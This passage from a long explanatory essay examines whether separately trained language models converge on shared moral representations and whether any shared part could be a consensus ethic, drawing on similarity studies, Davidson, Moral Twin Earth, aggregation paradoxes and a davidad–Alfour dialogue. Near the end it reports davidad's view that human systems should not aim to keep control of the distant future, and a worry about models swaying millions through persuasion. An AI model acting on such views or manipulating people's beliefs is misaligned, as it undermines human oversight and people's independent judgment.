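| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

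When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either the middle one or the last, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that the question of global convergence is still open. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

They also found that about 88% of the links shared by two networks' trees join an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree measure therefore mostly captures the same information as the local measure, which weakens You and colleagues' case for global agreement.

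The neighbour trend may not be reliable either. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, it changed from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi and colleagues skipped a step that clips extreme activations. There is stronger evidence that networks share more neighbours than chance predicts than that they share more as they grow.

### Which kind of agreement matters for morality

Two networks can make the same predictions and still arrange their activations differently. For instance, one network can stretch its activations and undo the stretch in its final layer, which leaves the output unchanged. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear networks to reproduce their input. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, none of the 48 pairs matched in neighbours or distances, however much training data they had. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. So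 a mismatch in distances is weak evidence against a shared moral model.

Agreement about which cases are neighbours is closer to what shared moral concepts would require. If two networks both place a broken promise between friends near a breach of contract, they probably both group cases by promising. But nearness depends heavily on topic, so a network may place an injection given at a patient's request near one given against the patient's will, though most people judge them very differently.

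Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest how networks could place the same items near each other but at different distances. They model an item's representation as a sum of a few attributes. An item has the same attributes in every network, but the weight of each attribute depends on the network's training. Items with many attributes in common are therefore neighbours in every good network, while the overall layout varies.

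This also applies to moral cases. Two networks could both represent a case as involving consent, suffering and the sanctity of life, but prioritize these concepts differently.

None of these measures can show whether two networks agree on verdicts. Suppose one network trains only on the first camp of the fully polarised population, in which two camps give opposite answers to everything, and a second network trains only on the other camp. The first network places the acts its camp approves of at +1 on a line and those it condemns at −1. The second does the same for its own camp, so every act switches sides but the distances between acts stay the same. The two networks could have the same neighbours, the same tree and a perfect CKA score, yet give opposite verdicts on every act.

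Base models train on text from opposing moral camps, so one model's moral judgments wouldn't be the reverse of another's. A researcher would still have to compare their verdicts to find out whether they agree.

Model stitching is a better test of the structure behind the verdicts than comparing distances. Huh and colleagues review experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple learned map, and the combined network often worked well. A researcher could fit such a map between two base models on text that never mentions euthanasia, then test the combined model on essays from both sides of the euthanasia debate. If it predicted the essays nearly as well as the second model does alone, the two models would be handling consent and suffering in compatible ways.

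Even a successful stitch would not show what the shared structure represents. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection to the Platonic hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state in someone's brain occurs when they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light, correlation can't settle whether it represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Landau and Keren favour theories on which the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for. They think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

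A direction that separates condemned acts from approved ones is ambiguous in the same way. It might represent wrongness, what most English-speaking writers call wrong, or that disapproving words are about to follow. In a base model, the later layers use the direction to predict words, which favours the last two readings.

### Convergence that breaks under pressure

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often converge, but claims only that similar pressures and similar data lead to similar concepts, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies. Wentworth goes further and concludes that the world itself supplies those concepts. One universal pressure is to save bits. An apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a learner usually needs only a few numbers, such as its position and momentum.

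According to the post, aliens arriving on Earth would probably already have arithmetic and geometry, because they live under the same physics. They would probably share our concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only if they had studied Earth or trained on human data. A language model does train on human data, so on this view it should acquire the concept of a promise, but it would get that concept from the people who wrote the text.

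The post's main example is image classifiers. A standard classifier agrees with people about which photographs show an apple, but an attacker can add a pattern, barely visible to a person, that makes it confidently label the apple a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches ours on ordinary photographs but not on images that nobody would take by accident. Fort and a co-author greatly reduced the problem by training classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could also understand, such as recolouring an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. Classifiers could therefore learn a human-like concept, but this depended on how the network was designed.

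According to the post, some people think that Claude Opus 3, a model from the AI company Anthropic, shows that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. The post's author doesn't know whether they are right. If the concept is only convergent, a model's idea of goodness could agree with ours in very many cases and still diverge from ours once somebody optimises hard for the model's version.

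As a rough example, suppose a model scores a million possible actions from 0 to 10 and is right about 99% of them, and that no action it scores correctly gets more than 9. If it scores the other 10,000 at random, about 1,000 of them will get more than 9. The model misjudges only 1% of the actions, but its top-scoring action is almost certainly one of those.

Predicting text doesn't involve this kind of search, so the fragility matters little for a base model, but it matters a great deal for plans like Wentworth's, in which another system learns to pursue whatever the predictor has encoded as human values.

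Readers of the post disagreed about goodness too. One guessed that different kinds of agents wouldn't reliably arrive at the human concept of "good", though it might be a natural abstraction for a learner that has to predict humans. Another argued that moral instincts are adaptations to life as a social primate, so they should converge across human cultures but perhaps not among intelligent insects. Both comments are compatible with language models learning human morality, because these models are trained to predict humans.

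### Agreement that comes from the same data

If two language models were trained on the same text, their agreement is weak evidence that compression forces a particular result. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI researcher who had trained many generative models and found that nearly all of them reached the same point when trained for long enough on the same dataset. The researcher concluded that the dataset, not the architecture or other settings, determines a model's behaviour.

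Shi and colleagues' measurements of how neighbour overlap changes as the set of test items grows fit this. A larger set makes the test finer because the nearest neighbours are closer. Each doubling of the set cut the typical overlap between a language model and an image model by about a third, and between two image models by about 14%. The overlap between Pythia models trained from different random starting points hardly changed. These models shared both a design and training text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

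Comparisons between image models and language models largely avoid this problem, so they are the best evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, but they are the least useful for morality. Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that agreement between two models can't exceed the information their inputs share. For example, a picture of a doctor with a syringe doesn't show whether the patient asked for the injection.

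*An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". This is a serious limitation for physics, because the filter stands between the model and what it is supposed to represent. It matters less for a model of people's moral outlooks, which is supposed to represent human judgments. But then agreement between models shows that they learned about the same people.

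The studies that have tested models from several developers on moral material mostly show shared concepts, as the steering experiments did. Scores against human judgments are weaker evidence that models reach the same verdicts. Two models that are each right 81% of the time, roughly the lowest score in Alizadeh and colleagues' first test of their coherence method, could disagree with each other on up to 38% of the claims. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 69%. Agreement above 69% would mean that they share more mistakes than chance would produce, and overlapping training data would be the first explanation to check.

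Assistant training is another source of agreement between models. Developers who ask for helpful, harmless answers and collect ratings from similar people will get assistants that answer in a similar style, whatever their base models learned. This training can also make models differ, as it did with the Llama and Qwen models' responses to moral steering. A comparison of two assistants therefore reflects their developers' choices as well as anything compression produced. Comparing their base models removes at least the effect of assistant training.

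## Would the shared part be a consensus ethic?

Even if the base models of several companies agreed on everything, including their predictions about contested cases, the part they share could still fall short of a consensus ethic by only describing which moral outlooks people have.

A consensus ethic has to contain verdicts. A learner with the concept of consent knows which facts matter in the euthanasia debate, but an ethic also includes a judgment, in at least some cases, of whether the doctor acted wrongly. It also needs an ordering for cases where values conflict. The two writers who discussed the nurse's lie may both value honesty and mercy, but the nurse can't work out what to do from a list containing both values. The people who supposedly share the ethic also have to accept it. A committee could write a code halfway between Catholic and utilitarian teaching, but if Catholics and utilitarians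 both rejected it, the code would just be another moral outlook.

### Davidson's argument from understanding

The strongest reason to expect a consensus is the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that people couldn't understand one another at all unless they shared many of their values. He makes this argument in "Expressing Evaluations" and "The Objectivity of Values", both collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

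Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can find out which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, but doesn't yet know what any of them means. The interpreter has to work out the speaker's meanings, beliefs and desires together, because the evidence for each depends on the other two.

If the interpreter knew the speaker's desires, he could work out her beliefs from her choices. In Davidson's example, a climber wants a view into the next valley. K1 is the easier climb but may not have the view, while K2 is harder and certainly has it. Suppose she values climbing K1 and seeing the valley at 1, climbing K1 and seeing nothing at 0, and climbing K2 at 1/2. If she thinks the chance of a view from K1 is p, then K1 is worth p to her, and she will choose it if p is more than 1/2. Her choice shows whether she thinks the view is more likely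 than not. With enough choices, the interpreter can measure the strength of all her beliefs and desires. But the method works only if he already knows what she is choosing between, and he doesn't know that when her language is unknown to him.

He also can't separate beliefs from desires by behaviour alone. If a speaker snatches her hand out of a fire, she may believe that fire burns and hate being burned, or she may love being burned and believe that fire is soothing.

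Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker responds to the world much as he would. If she accepts a sentence when and only when it is raining nearby, he guesses that it means "it is raining", which assumes that she notices rain and is usually right about it. If she pulls her hand out of the fire, he assumes that she dislikes pain, because he does. Davidson argues that an interpreter has no other way to begin, so common ground is "not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it".

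Davidson's view of interpretation limits how much people can disagree. Two people disagree about whether an act is cruel only if they mean the same thing by "cruel", and we have no reason to think they do unless they agree about many other cases. In the fully polarised population, two camps favour opposite answers to all 100 moral questions. If those questions covered the whole of morality, Davidson's interpreter would suspect that one camp's word for "permissible" meant "forbidden", rather than conclude that the camps disagreed about everything. So complete polarisation makes sense only on a limited set of questions, when the camps agree on many others.

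Authors who understand their opponents well enough to argue with them must already have a good deal in common with them, so the overlap between moral outlooks is not just an accident of the training data.

Davidson goes further and expects people who fully understood one another and had all the non-evaluative facts right to agree on their basic values. He treats any difference that ignorance or confusion can't explain as a sign of bad interpretation. He repeats the writer Bruce Chatwin's account of Patagonia, where Darwin took the local people's language for a series of grunts, but a missionary later found that it had a complex grammar and a large vocabulary.

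But Davidson doesn't claim that common ground settles hard cases. He thinks correct moral principles can conflict, as when someone has innocently made two promises and can't keep both. He accepts that very difficult or unusual moral problems may have no clear answer, and he regrets that he knows of no method for finding the right decision.

### How much charity guarantees

In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument and concludes that it supports agreement only on a small core of values. The clearest examples are rather formal, such as being consistent, taking all the evidence into account, and acting on one's own best judgment. An interpreter can't make sense of a speaker who lacks these altogether. But Davidson says that ideas of fairness and justice have no special role in working out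 what other people think.

Charity also requires a lot of agreement overall without requiring it on any particular question. Lillehammer borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud. We could still understand this person if her other beliefs and desires were ordinary. The same goes for someone with one appalling moral view. So we can't use charity to draw up a list of verdicts that everyone must share.

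Davidson expects wider agreement because he thinks people who use the same moral concept must accept the same criteria for applying it. If they still disagree, one of them must have a fact wrong. Lillehammer replies that the criteria may themselves be matters of value. Whether it is right to pay a man a compliment may depend on whether it will do him any good, and two people who know all the non-evaluative facts could disagree about that. People also dispute the criteria. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all claim to believe in justice, but they disagree about what makes a society just.

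Citizens of a country that had to choose an income tax would still disagree, even if we said that these groups have different concepts of justice and so aren't really disagreeing about justice. They would disagree about which concept to follow.

*Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* similarly concludes that Davidson's argument falls short of establishing a genuine form of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks.

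### Predicting a value without holding it

Davidson's interpreter starts with his own values and uses them to understand the speaker. A base model starts training with random parameters, so it has no values to use and learns instead from text by millions of people. After training on many descriptions of people who snatch their hands out of fires and complain of the pain, it will predict that the next person who does so dislikes pain.

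In Baxter's terms, the learner has a prior over outlooks that serves the same purpose as charity. It makes the pain-lover who thinks fire is soothing very improbable, because such people rarely appear in the data. The learner has to assume that the next author resembles earlier ones, without having to resemble any of them itself. Davidson's argument therefore supports the claim that the authors have much in common, but leaves open whether a model that predicts them shares any of it.

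People also predict values they don't hold. A caterer who isn't Jewish can learn which dishes an observant Jewish client will refuse, including dishes the two have never discussed, without believing that eating pork is wrong. Davidson could fairly reply that the caterer and the client still share a great deal, such as wanting the guests to enjoy themselves and expecting people to keep their agreements. That common ground may be what lets the caterer understand the client at all. But he can predict what the dietary rule forbids without sharing it.

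A harder objection is that nobody can grasp a thick concept like "cruel" without sharing the concern behind it. Suppose somebody knows that "cruel" applies to beating a dog and has to decide whether it applies to keeping a parrot alone in a cage. A list of past examples won't settle this. They need to know that parrots are social and that people who call things cruel care about suffering. But imagining what other people care about seems to be enough, since novelists can write convincing murderers without sharing their motives.

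The best evidence that a model can predict a moral verdict without holding it comes from cases where the same model predicts opposing verdicts. When Kozlowski and colleagues had one model answer as a liberal and then as a conservative, it placed contested actions at opposite ends of the same scale of acceptability. If predicting a verdict required holding it, the model would have to hold both opposing verdicts.

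Davidson probably wouldn't have counted a base model as an interpreter. In "Turing's Test", he argues that a machine's typed answers could show that it had mastered the grammar of a language but not that it meant anything by its words. To mean anything, the machine would need a history of dealing with objects and other people. An interpreter would also have to see what in the world caused its responses to find out whether it meant anything. On this view, a model that has only read text has no values of its own, shared or otherwise.

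Pock, Ye and Moore take nearly the opposite view in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*. They propose a theory of meaning that extends beyond humans and suggest that language models already grasp human constructions such as morality, gender and race "in concept". But a model could have that grasp without being committed to any moral view. A commenter on *Dialogue*, an exchange between davidad and Gabriel Alfour about whether a natural abstraction of good exists, made the same distinction: "The model may know what good means but not care."

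### Moral Twin Earth

Two communities can also use the word "good" for the same purpose while applying different standards. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals. The cannibals call people good for being bold and collecting scalps, while the missionary calls people good for being gentle. Hare thought that the two sides really disagree about who is good, so they must mean the same thing by the word, which both use to commend people.

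Plunkett (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics*, examines the inference from genuine disagreement to shared meaning. The inference can fail because people can also disagree about how to use a word. For example, two people who argue about whether a racehorse is an athlete may know all the same facts about the horse and disagree only about how to use "athlete."

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons built a more elaborate version in the early 1990s, called Moral Twin Earth. They were arguing against the theory that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives an example of how the theory works. If our praise and blame are regulated by whether actions maximise happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

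Suppose there is a planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like ours. Its people also use "right" and "wrong" to praise, to blame and to decide what to do, but they apply the words by strict rules, such as a rule against breaking promises, whatever the effect on happiness. On each planet, a man promises a dying friend that he will burn her letters, then learns that publishing them would delight thousands of readers and hurt nobody. People on Earth say it is right to publish them, and people on Twin Earth say it is wrong.

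According to the theory Horgan and Timmons were attacking, the two planets' words refer to different properties, so both statements can be true and the planets aren't disagreeing. Most people who hear the story think the planets do disagree. In Hilary Putnam's original Twin Earth, by contrast, the lakes contain a different liquid that people also call "water", and nobody thinks the two planets disagree about water.

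According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the Moral Twin Earth objection is fatal to any naturalist theory it applies to, though the paper offers a way out. Freiman (2014) explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that if the argument works, moral facts could differ between two worlds with the same relevant natural facts, which naturalists deny. The argument depends on the intuition that people on the two planets disagree. Jorn Sonderholm has tried to explain that intuition away, and Horgan and Timmons defend it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

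The question about language models doesn't depend on who wins this argument. Two models trained separately on the two planets' writing could represent "right" in much the same way and still make opposite predictions about the letters, just as networks trained on opposite camps could.

A base model trained on the writing of both planets could have a single representation of "right", as the thing people praise and try to do, and use what it inferred about the author's planet to determine which standard applies. That would be a good example of shared structure, but it would not include a judgment about the letters.

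Davidson's argument limits how different the two planets can be. If Twin Earth's people praised murder and blamed kindness, we would suspect that we had mistranslated them. The story works because the planets agree about most cases and differ about a few, but people would most need a consensus ethic in those few.

### Three candidates for the consensus

One candidate is the average outlook, meaning the majority verdict on each question. Nobody may hold it. Suppose three equally large groups answer three questions about the doctor's injection:

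| | May people choose when to die? | May doctors do for patients whatever patients may do for themselves? | May the doctor give the injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone who answers yes to the first two questions must also answer yes to the third to be consistent. Each group's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

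Majority preferences can also fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose people fall into three equal groups. The first ranks honesty above mercy above loyalty, the second ranks mercy above loyalty above honesty, and the third ranks loyalty above honesty above mercy. Two-thirds of people then put honesty above mercy, two-thirds put mercy above loyalty, and two-thirds put loyalty above honesty. No ranking of the three values agrees with all of these majorities.

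A good base model would write as a member of one group or another, in the right proportions, rather than in the voice of the average outlook. It would give "yes" a probability of 2/3 on each of the first two questions taken alone. But once a text contained two yeses, only Group 1 could have written it, so the model would be certain of a third.

The overlap is a safer candidate because it consists of the verdicts that every camp accepts. But it contains no verdict on any contested question, and it shrinks as the number of camps grows. If each camp rejects a different random 5% of otherwise agreed verdicts, ten camps will all accept about 60% of them, and 50 camps will all accept only about 8%. Real camps don't dissent at random, so their overlap would shrink more slowly. The overlap also includes little ranking of values, since people who accept both honesty and mercy often disagree about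 which should take priority.

The political philosopher John Rawls described a richer kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. He argued that a society can be just and stable even when its citizens hold deeply different religious and philosophical views, if they all accept the same principles of political justice, each for reasons drawn from their own view. A believer might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, a follower of Kant because people should govern their own lives, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery.

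Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, in which each side accepts toleration only because it isn't strong enough to win. The verdicts are the same in both cases, but a truce ends when the balance of power changes. Finding an overlapping consensus in a language model would therefore require examining the reasons it predicts for each camp, not just the verdicts. If the model predicted that a religious party would keep defending toleration after winning a large majority, it would be representing a consensus of Rawls's kind.

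People who agree on a rule for different reasons can also disagree about new cases. The believer and the utilitarian both oppose forced conversion, but may disagree about whether parents should be free to raise their children in a strict sect. And Rawls intended his consensus to cover basic political questions among people willing to cooperate on fair terms, not all of morality. He once suggested in a footnote that any reasonable balance of the relevant political values would give women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months. After critics objected, he explained that he had meant this as his opinion, not as an argument.

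### Reading agreement off a map

A learner with a map of disagreement can calculate where people agree. The social network X, formerly Twitter, runs a system that does something like this. Its Community Notes feature lets volunteers attach notes to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could push through whatever notes it liked. Instead, it fits this formula to the ratings:

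predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's factor f_u is their position on a scale that the fitting process works out from who tends to rate alike, without anyone labelling the raters. The note's factor f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note's intercept i_n is the approval that the other terms don't account for. X shows a note widely only if its intercept is high enough, which generally requires good ratings from people who usually disagree.

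The same formula can be applied to the two-camp example if authors replace the raters and moral questions replace the notes. Count approval as +1 and condemnation as −1, and suppose that the usual verdict is approval on half of the agreed questions and condemnation on the other half, so that μ is zero. Give authors in camp A a factor of +1 and authors in camp B a factor of −1. Without any further adjustment, the formula gives these values:

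| Question | Camp A approves | Camp B approves | Intercept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 95% | 95% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Contested | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Partly shared | 95% | 65% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The agreed question has only an intercept, and the contested one has only a factor. Real questions often resemble the partly shared one, which wasn't in the original example. A learner that stored these numbers would have a record of how the outlooks disagree, and the intercept column would contain the consensus core.

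Unequal camps cause a problem. Suppose that camp A has 80% of the authors. On the contested question, 74% of all authors now approve. With factors of +1 and −1, the intercept is still zero. But the ratings alone don't determine where zero lies on the scale. If we subtract 0.6 from every author's factor, so that the average author is at zero, the camps' factors become +0.4 and −1.6. The intercept rises to 0.48, and every prediction stays exactly the same:

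camp A: 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8

camp B: 0.48 − 1.6 × 0.8 = −0.8

An intercept of 0.48 only reflects the majority's lean, so the same map can show either no consensus on this question or a moderate one, depending on where its designers put the middle. X's formula penalises large intercepts more heavily than large factors, which pushes the fit towards explaining ratings by camp. That penalty is a choice about what should count as agreement. The agreed question has a factor of zero, so its intercept is 0.9 wherever the middle is.

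Even a high intercept shows only that both camps approve, not whether their agreement is an overlapping consensus or a truce. It also depends on whose writing is in the data. If the formula were fitted to the writing of a slaveholding society, the claim that slavery is permissible might get a high intercept, because nearly all the authors would be free and the people with most reason to object would have written almost nothing.

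### Davidad and Alfour on hard cases

In *Dialogue* (2026), davidad claims that models now have something better than a record of human agreement. He thinks frontier models grasped a natural abstraction of goodness at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He believes the most efficient way to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and correcting them, by which he means finding more coherent explanations.

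Alfour, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, denies that humans or language models have discovered any such abstraction. He argues that human morality works reasonably well close to ordinary experience and fails badly outside it. He also argues that anyone who had discovered what goodness is should be able to answer practical questions, such as those about abortion, embryo selection and extreme concentrations of power.

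Asked about abortion, Davidad says that fetuses gradually acquire moral importance as they develop, so abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, while abortion once the fetus could survive outside the womb is extremely serious. He adds that this is a moral truth and not a policy, since restricting access to abortion tends not to produce the results people want.

Alfour objects that many people do see moral weight in the first few weeks. He also doubts that viability matters so much, because most babies couldn't survive without their parents either. He isn't sure the moral question would change much if somebody had the technology to incubate a three-month fetus and was willing to do it. Davidad agrees that early abortion isn't neutral. He says people may treat it as a very strong consideration, "but only in their own case".

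That condition decides the argument in favour of one side. Opponents who believe a fetus has a right to life don't see abortion as a private matter, just as other people don't see killing an adult as one. Many people hold Davidad's moderate view, but the strongest opponents of abortion would reject it, so it doesn't meet the requirement of acceptance.

davidad distinguishes coercive embryo selection programmes from voluntary ones, and programmes that shrink the gene pool from those that expand it. He thinks it is good to give people voluntary options that expand the pool, though perhaps only after society can guarantee everyone a basic level of abundance. Alfour thinks that coercion matters more than the effect on the gene pool, and that whether a programme shrinks or expands the pool depends almost entirely on how one measures it. He mainly worries that people would find it very hard to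 trust whoever sets the criteria for the genes of future humans.

Both reject coercive eugenics, as we would expect from the overlap. Voluntary selection is the contested case, and they disagree about which considerations should decide it.

Davidad and Alfour both think it would be bad for a single agent to dominate everyone else. Alfour infers that building systems much more powerful than humans is wrong in itself, because the stronger party can compel the weaker. Davidad thinks such domination is unlikely, since a model like Claude Opus runs as millions of copies, none with much advantage over the others. He would let capabilities keep growing, because he thinks stopping now would also be dangerous. Agreeing that domination is bad doesn't settle what anyone should do, partly because the two men expect different things to happen.

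This tested davidad's answers, not a model's, and a disagreement between two people is weak evidence about what a network contains. The evidence for his larger claim is harder to assess. He says that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture the abstraction at all, and that people with over 1,000 hours of experience with language models can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He regained his own confidence that there is a canonical concept of good after discussing it with models.

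Alfour suspects that people tend to draw out answers that match their own psychology. We should expect this from a system that infers who it is talking to. Somebody who discusses ethics with a model for hundreds of hours gives it a lot of evidence about their outlook, and its replies may come to fit that outlook whether or not it has learned anything deeper.

Another reader of the dialogue suggested a way to check whether a model reports only the dominant view in its surroundings. The reader said that early or limited versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes took the Russian position on the war in Ukraine, and moralized more about drug use, when asked in Russian. If so, the model was using a map of different groups' views, at least on those questions.

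Training on prediction alone also does not reward a model for correcting authors' mistakes. Suppose 30% of authors condemn a harmless act because of a factual mistake. The best predictor assigns condemnation a probability of 30%. A model that lowered this to 10%, because those authors ought to know better, would have an average prediction loss about 0.22 bits higher on that question.

Davidad's fuller account partly avoids this problem. In Vals and davidad, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says pretraining on all human literature already leads a model to a "pretty good explanation" of what it means to be good or wise. But he describes human culture as only a starting point and expects most of the improvement to come later, as models help produce their own training data and rewards.

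He thinks the foundation of ethics is whatever the largest coalition of minds, across all possible universes, would settle on, and he says explicitly that it isn't human values. So the ethic he has in mind isn't a consensus among the people whose writing trained the models. He expects independent minds to agree on non-coercion, compassion and the relief of suffering, but not necessarily on "one man, one vote" or on the cosmic value of incense offerings. He also thinks that recognisably human systems shouldn't aim to keep control of the distant future. Many of the people who wrote the training text would reject that.

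Davidad replies that people would come to accept the ethic if they reflected for long enough, because he expects different paths of reflection to converge. Davidson expected similar convergence among people who understood one another and had their facts right. Lillehammer's objection, that a conflict between values may have more than one coherent resolution, applies to both views. People could therefore reflect carefully and reach different conclusions.

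Davidad and Alfour at least discuss what would count as evidence. Davidad compares morality to integration in mathematics. The concept is simple, but calculating particular integrals takes many unrelated tricks, and people could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral properly. Alfour answers that we would then expect to find whole classes of solved moral problems. Davidad suggests the rights to life and property, the rule of law, and animal welfare as examples. Alfour thinks the qualifications attached to such rights show how little we understand them.

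Davidad predicts that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have largely dissolved by 2032. Alfour would count it as progress if solutions to lasting disputes, such as those over abortion, euthanasia and prisons, became common knowledge, but only if this didn't happen through "mass LLM psychosis". If millions of people came to agree about euthanasia because they had all been asking the same few models, their agreement would show how persuasive the models were, not that the models had found a consensus in what people wrote.
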